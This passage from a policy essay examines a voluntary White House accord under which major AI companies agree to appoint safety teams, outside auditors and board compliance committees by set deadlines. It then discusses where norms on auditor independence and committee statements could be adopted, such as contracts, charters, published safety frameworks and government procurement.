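The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which the White House now lists as SpaceX. In early December they agreed on dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, took from a White House statement:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team to watch over the safety of its models |
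| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Make public a dated plan for its technical controls on safety |
| 31 January 2027 | Bring basic internal standards for these controls into force |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of the board to check compliance |

All of this is voluntary. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce it. Stan also noted that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore truthfully advertise on 1 January that it has an independent safety auditor, even if the auditor has not yet examined anything.

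### Where companies could adopt the norms

Contracts with external auditors are the most urgent opportunity because the companies must sign them by the end of December. A contract could give the auditor control of its conclusions, require a log of redactions and forbid the company to cite the audit without linking to the published text. Brundage and colleagues favour standard terms for such contracts, partly because they make it harder for a company to seek out a lenient auditor.

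The board committees could adopt the other norms in January, when they meet to review compliance. They could write the norms into a charter, the document that sets out a committee's powers and duties. This would be quick and cheap, but the board could change the charter just as easily.

A company covered by SB 53 could make a stronger commitment by putting the norms in its published safety framework. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Forlini that companies choose their own rules under the law but then have to follow them. Nobody seems to have tested whether that applies to rules about a committee's public statements. If it does, a launch film featuring the committee's chair could expose the company to a penalty. That risk might lead cautious lawyers to keep the norms out of the framework.

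Public authorities could ask for more. OpenAI's agreements with California and Delaware already include its safety committee, and a future agreement could specify who speaks for the company. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits of AI companies that sell to them, and a purchasing contract could also require the company to publish its committee's findings in full. According to Mascellino, the accord leaves open the possibility of turning its commitments into law. If legislators do so, they will have to decide whether the independent board committee should report only to its board or also to the public.
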